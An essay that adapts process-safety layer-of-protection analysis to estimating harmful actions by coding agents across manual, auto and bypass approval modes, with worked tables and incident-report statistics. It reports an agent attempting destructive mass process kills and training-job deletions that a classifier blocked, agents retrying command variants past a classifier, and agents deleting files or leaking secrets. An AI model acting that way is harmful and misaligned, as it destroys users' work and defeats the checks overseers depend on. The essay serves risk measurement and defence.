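- A conditional modifier is a probability that applies after the release of material or energy, such as the chance that a gas cloud ignites or that someone is standing nearby.

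The analyst multiplies them:

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × probability of the enabling condition × probability of failure on demand of each safeguard × conditional modifiers

*Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes a reactor that works in eight-hour batches. Each batch has two critical hours, when a loss of cooling can make the reaction run away. Suppose the plant runs 440 batches a year, so the critical hours add up to 880, or 10% of the year. Suppose also the cooling fails once in ten years, the relief valve fails one time in 100, and someone is within range half the time. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00005 injuries a year, or one in 20,000 years.

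The enabling condition here is the 10% time at risk. Bridges and colleagues print this calculation with the warning "DO NOT USE THIS EQUATION". The cooling can also fail outside the critical hours and go unnoticed until the next batch runs away. The factor should then be 1 instead of 0.1, and the estimate becomes one injury in 2,000 years. AIChE's guidelines allow a time-at-risk factor only if failures come to light almost immediately, or if the plant reliably finds and fixes hidden failures before the risky period begins. At this reactor, that could mean alarms on the cooling water and a rule that operators must check the alarms before starting the critical phase.

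Bridges and Dowell, who say they helped originate LOPA, advised against publishing those guidelines because engineers often misapplied the factors. When their consultancy reviewed about 200 scenarios for a large client, it found the time-at-risk factor wrong in essentially every case where the client had used it. Chastain, in *Use and Misuse of Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers*, calls such factors some of the most contentious in LOPA, but argues that they allow a more accurate estimate of the risk to people.

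### From a reactor to an agent

For an agent, the initiating event is an attempt at a harmful action. In one long session that Anthropic describes from its internal use, Claude tried to kill processes on roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers in a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The safeguard, auto mode's classifier, stopped the commands before they ran. The classifier's miss rate is its probability of failure on demand.

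The permission mode isn't quite an enabling condition, because an agent can attempt something harmful in any mode. The mode determines which safeguard applies. The analyst can therefore treat each mode as a separate scenario and add up the scenarios:

harmful actions = *T* × Σ *s*ₘ*a*ₘ*m*ₘ

Here *T* is the total number of agent-hours. For each mode, *s*ₘ is its share of those hours, *a*ₘ is the number of harmful attempts per hour, and *m*ₘ is the chance that the check misses an attempt. Suppose agents work for 10,000 hours and make one harmful attempt per 1,000 hours in every mode.

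| Mode | Share of hours | Harmful attempts | Chance the check misses | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 40% | 4.0 | 0.864 | 3.456 |
| Auto | 35% | 3.5 | 0.11 | 0.385 |
| Bypass | 25% | 2.5 | 1 | 2.500 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **10.0** | | **6.341** |

All the inputs are illustrative. The first two miss rates come from the experiment that measured how often testers and the classifier missed planted dangerous commands, and either could be quite different in ordinary work. The attempt rate and the shares are invented, though 25% is also the published share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode.

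More than half of the harmful actions happen in manual mode. If the analyst sets the manual miss rate to zero, the total falls from 6.3 to 2.9. She makes the same assumption, perhaps without noticing, if she counts only the hours when agents run without manual approval.

The formula also shows why more automatic approval doesn't have to mean more harm. In the earlier example, a hypothetical default change moved the shares for manual, auto and bypass mode from 65%, 10% and 25% to 20%, 65% and 15%. If those are shares of hours, automatic approval rises from 35% to 80% while the expected number of harmful actions falls from 8.2 to 3.9. Part of the fall comes from the smaller bypass share, and the rest from people's high miss rate. If people missed only 5% of harmful attempts, the expected number would still fall, from 2.9 to 2.3, but only because of the smaller bypass share, since the number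 in manual and auto mode together would rise by about 0.4.

So far the calculation uses only the mode, but someone may be watching an agent in auto or bypass mode and interrupt it. Let *u* be the fraction of a mode's hours that is unattended, and *i* the chance that a watcher stops a harmful action that the check missed. The analyst multiplies that mode's harmful actions by 1 − (1 − *u*)*i*. If 60% of the bypass hours are unattended and watchers stop half of the harmful actions, the estimate of 2.5 falls to 2.0. If watchers stop only a tenth, it falls to 2.4. For a deletion that takes a few milliseconds, *i* is practically zero, so the unattended share barely affects the estimate.

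### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose a company's incident log contains 6.3 harmful actions per 10,000 agent-hours across all modes. This rate is already an average over all the company's use, so if nothing changes, the next 10,000 hours will again produce about 6.3 harmful actions. An analyst who considers only bypass mode dangerous might multiply the rate by that mode's 25% share of hours and wrongly predict 1.6. Multiplying by the share is correct only when the rate counts harmful actions per bypass hour. In the example that rate is 1 per 1,000 hours, so 2,500 bypass hours produce 2.5 harmful actions.

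Plant engineers make a similar mistake with conditional modifiers, such as the chance of ignition or injury. AIChE's *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* warns that some companies' severity categories already allow for these chances, so multiplying by them would count them twice.

An analyst can also easily count human review twice. She might leave out the manual hours because a person supervises them, which reduces the 6.3 to 2.9. She might then multiply by 0.864, because people catch some harmful commands when they answer prompts, to get 2.5. But the remaining hours have almost no prompts, so the second reduction mostly repeats the first.

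Multiplying the effects of two safeguards on the same action can also overstate their protection, because they may miss the same things. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, measure a control by dividing the chance of catastrophe without it by the chance with it. They allow analysts to multiply these factors when the controls work roughly independently, but say that overlapping controls need a joint model. In the planted-command experiment, the testers alone would score 1.16 and the classifier alone 9.1, which multiply to 10.5, while the actual figure for both together is 9.6. The error is small only because the testers caught so little. If two classifiers each missed 10% of harmful commands, multiplying would suggest that 1% get past both, but the figure would be 10% if they missed the same commands.

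### Hours, tasks and attempts

The shares in the formula have to be shares of hours, because the attempt rate is per hour. Suppose the 40%, 35% and 25% were shares of sessions instead, and bypass sessions ran three times as long as the others. Bypass mode would then take up half the hours, and the expected number of harmful actions would rise from 6.3 to 7.6.

The example also assumes the same attempt rate in every mode, which is harder to defend. AIChE's guidance reserves enabling conditions for states that are independent of the rest of the accident sequence. Permission modes are not independent of it, because people choose them to suit the task. If an engineer switches to manual approval for production systems, the most dangerous work happens in manual mode. An engineer who uses bypass mode only in a throwaway container reserves it for harmless work. The table keeps the shares of hours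 and the total of ten attempts the same and changes only how the attempts are distributed across modes.

| Where most harmful attempts occur | Manual | Auto | Bypass | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to hours | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Manual mode | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8.0 |
| Auto mode | 1 | 8 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Bypass mode | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9.0 |

Primatech's *Addressing Enablers in LOPA* warns that such dependencies can make an estimate too optimistic. Here they can make the estimate of harm too low or too high.

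Agents seem to fail differently in different settings. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 49% of the episodes from command-line tools and 32% of those from code editors. It had written faulty code in 8% of the command-line episodes and 23% of the editor episodes. These figures are shares of episodes, so they don't give an attempt rate for any mode, but they cast doubt on using a single rate for all work. The method also leaves out mistakes that no developer mentioned in the chat, which probably include many from unattended runs.

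The safeguard can also affect the number of attempts, because a blocked agent tries another approach. If the agent tries three versions of the same harmful command, and the classifier has an independent 11% chance of missing each, at least one will get through about 30% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a classifier that catches one version will often catch the next.

Hidden failures cause the same problem here as in the reactor. A programmer may watch an agent write a cleanup script and not notice that it names the wrong folder. If a scheduled job runs the script at three in the morning, the damage happens unattended even though the mistake was made while the programmer was watching. Multiplying the rate of such mistakes by the unattended share would therefore leave out accidents that will still happen.

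### Carrying a range

According to Bridges and colleagues, a typical number in a LOPA calculation is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. The attempt rate of agents, which nobody has measured well, seems at least that uncertain. The other inputs have narrower ranges.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts per 1,000 hours | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that a person misses one | 0.40 | 0.864 | 0.95 |
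| Chance that the classifier misses one | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Bypass share of hours | 14% | 25% | 50% |

The range for people corresponds to refusing between 5% and 60% of harmful requests. The upper value for the classifier comes from Anthropic's earlier test on real cases of agents overstepping. The lower value, 7%, is the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier. Anthropic cautions against applying this figure to real traffic. The range for the bypass share covers bypass sessions that run between half as long and three times as long as other sessions. Whatever the bypass share, the remaining hours are split between manual and auto mode in a ratio of 40 to 35.

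With the attempt rate fixed at its central value, the low inputs together give 3.5 harmful actions and the high ones give 7.9. With the attempt rate included, the extremes are 0.35 and 79. It is unlikely that every input is at its extreme at once, so the analyst can combine the uncertainties instead. If the errors are independent and multiply the result by factors of up to *f*₁ and *f*₂ in either direction, the combined factor is roughly

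10^√((log₁₀ *f*₁)² + (log₁₀ *f*₂)²)

The attempt rate is uncertain by a factor of 10, and everything else by a factor of about 1.5. The combined uncertainty is a factor of 10.4, so the range around 6.3 runs from 0.6 to 66. Knowing the shares and miss rates perfectly would only narrow that range to between 0.6 and 63. Better data on the unattended share will therefore barely improve the absolute estimate until someone measures the attempt rate.

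A company could start with its auto mode logs. Suppose reviewers find that 31 of the actions blocked over 35,000 hours would have caused harm. If the classifier catches 89% of such attempts, there were about 35 attempts in total, or one per 1,000 hours. The reviewers have to exclude safe actions that the classifier blocked by mistake, and the result applies only to the kind of work people do in auto mode.

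The shares are much more useful for comparing two policies. In the default-change example, the expected harm fell from 8.2 to 3.9, a reduction of 52%. That percentage is the same whether agents make one or ten harmful attempts per 1,000 hours, as long as the rate doesn't vary between modes.

LOPA's conventions suggest that the unattended share doesn't need to be very precise. Primatech lets analysts replace a probability of 0.5 or more with 1, and AIChE notes that some companies accept an enabling condition only if it reduces the frequency at least tenfold. An unattended share of 45% or 74%, as in the earlier example of an invented company, wouldn't reduce it that much.

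An average can also hide a short period of high risk, which AIChE calls peak risk. Suppose a company uses bypass mode for ten hours a year to move its customer database, and the chance of a catastrophic deletion during those hours is 1% per hour. This adds only 0.1 to that year's expected number of harmful actions, but an annual chance of about 10% of losing the database is a good reason to have someone approve the steps.

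### What incident reports can add

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) come from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public vulnerability database. The researchers classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290, or 28%.

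The odds of bypass mode are 80 to 210 among the reports. Among Claude Code sessions, 25% start in bypass mode, so the odds are 25 to 75. The odds ratio is therefore (80 ÷ 210) ÷ (25 ÷ 75), or about 1.1, which, taken at face value, would suggest that bypass mode hardly raises the risk. The worked example gives a similar number, because a harmful attempt is 1 ÷ 0.864, or 1.16, times as likely to succeed in bypass mode as in manual mode.

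The agreement is a coincidence. The reports cover 13 products, and only 97 of the reports concern Claude Code. The 25% covers Claude Code alone and dates from several months after the last report. The 83 weaknesses aren't accidents. The 210 also include any report whose writer had turned off prompts without mentioning it. Modest changes to these assumptions change the result a lot.

| Assumption | Odds ratio |
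|---|---|
| 80 of 290 reports and 25% of sessions | 1.1 |
| Only 10% of sessions ran without prompts in the period | 3.4 |
| 40% of sessions ran without prompts in the period | 0.6 |
| All 80 reports are among the 158 confirmed incidents | 3.1 |
| Another 60 reports involved automatic approval without mentioning it | 2.8 |

Public reports aren't a random sample of accidents. Someone who turned off approval prompts may be too embarrassed to post, or may have lost an entire drive and want to warn others. A vendor could do much better by comparing confirmed incidents with a random sample of sessions from the same product and month, and recording the mode and running time of each.

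Incident reports are more useful for showing what can go wrong and how badly. Of the 207 incidents and attacks, 44% involved changing or overwriting files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. An analyst can use these categories to decide which accidents to calculate separately, since a backup helps after a deletion but not after a leak.

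The reports also give a rough conditional modifier for permanent damage. Users couldn't fully recover their losses in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. Applying that share to the 6.3 harmful actions gives 2.5 with permanent damage. This estimate is probably too high, because people are more likely to write about a lost drive than about a file they quickly restored. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of their episodes took up developers' effort and reduced their trust rather than causing irreversible damage. Applying the remaining 9.5% would give at most 0.6 actions with permanent damage. That figure is probably too low, because their episodes include many ordinary misunderstandings. The model that rated severity also agreed with the experts only 64% of the time.
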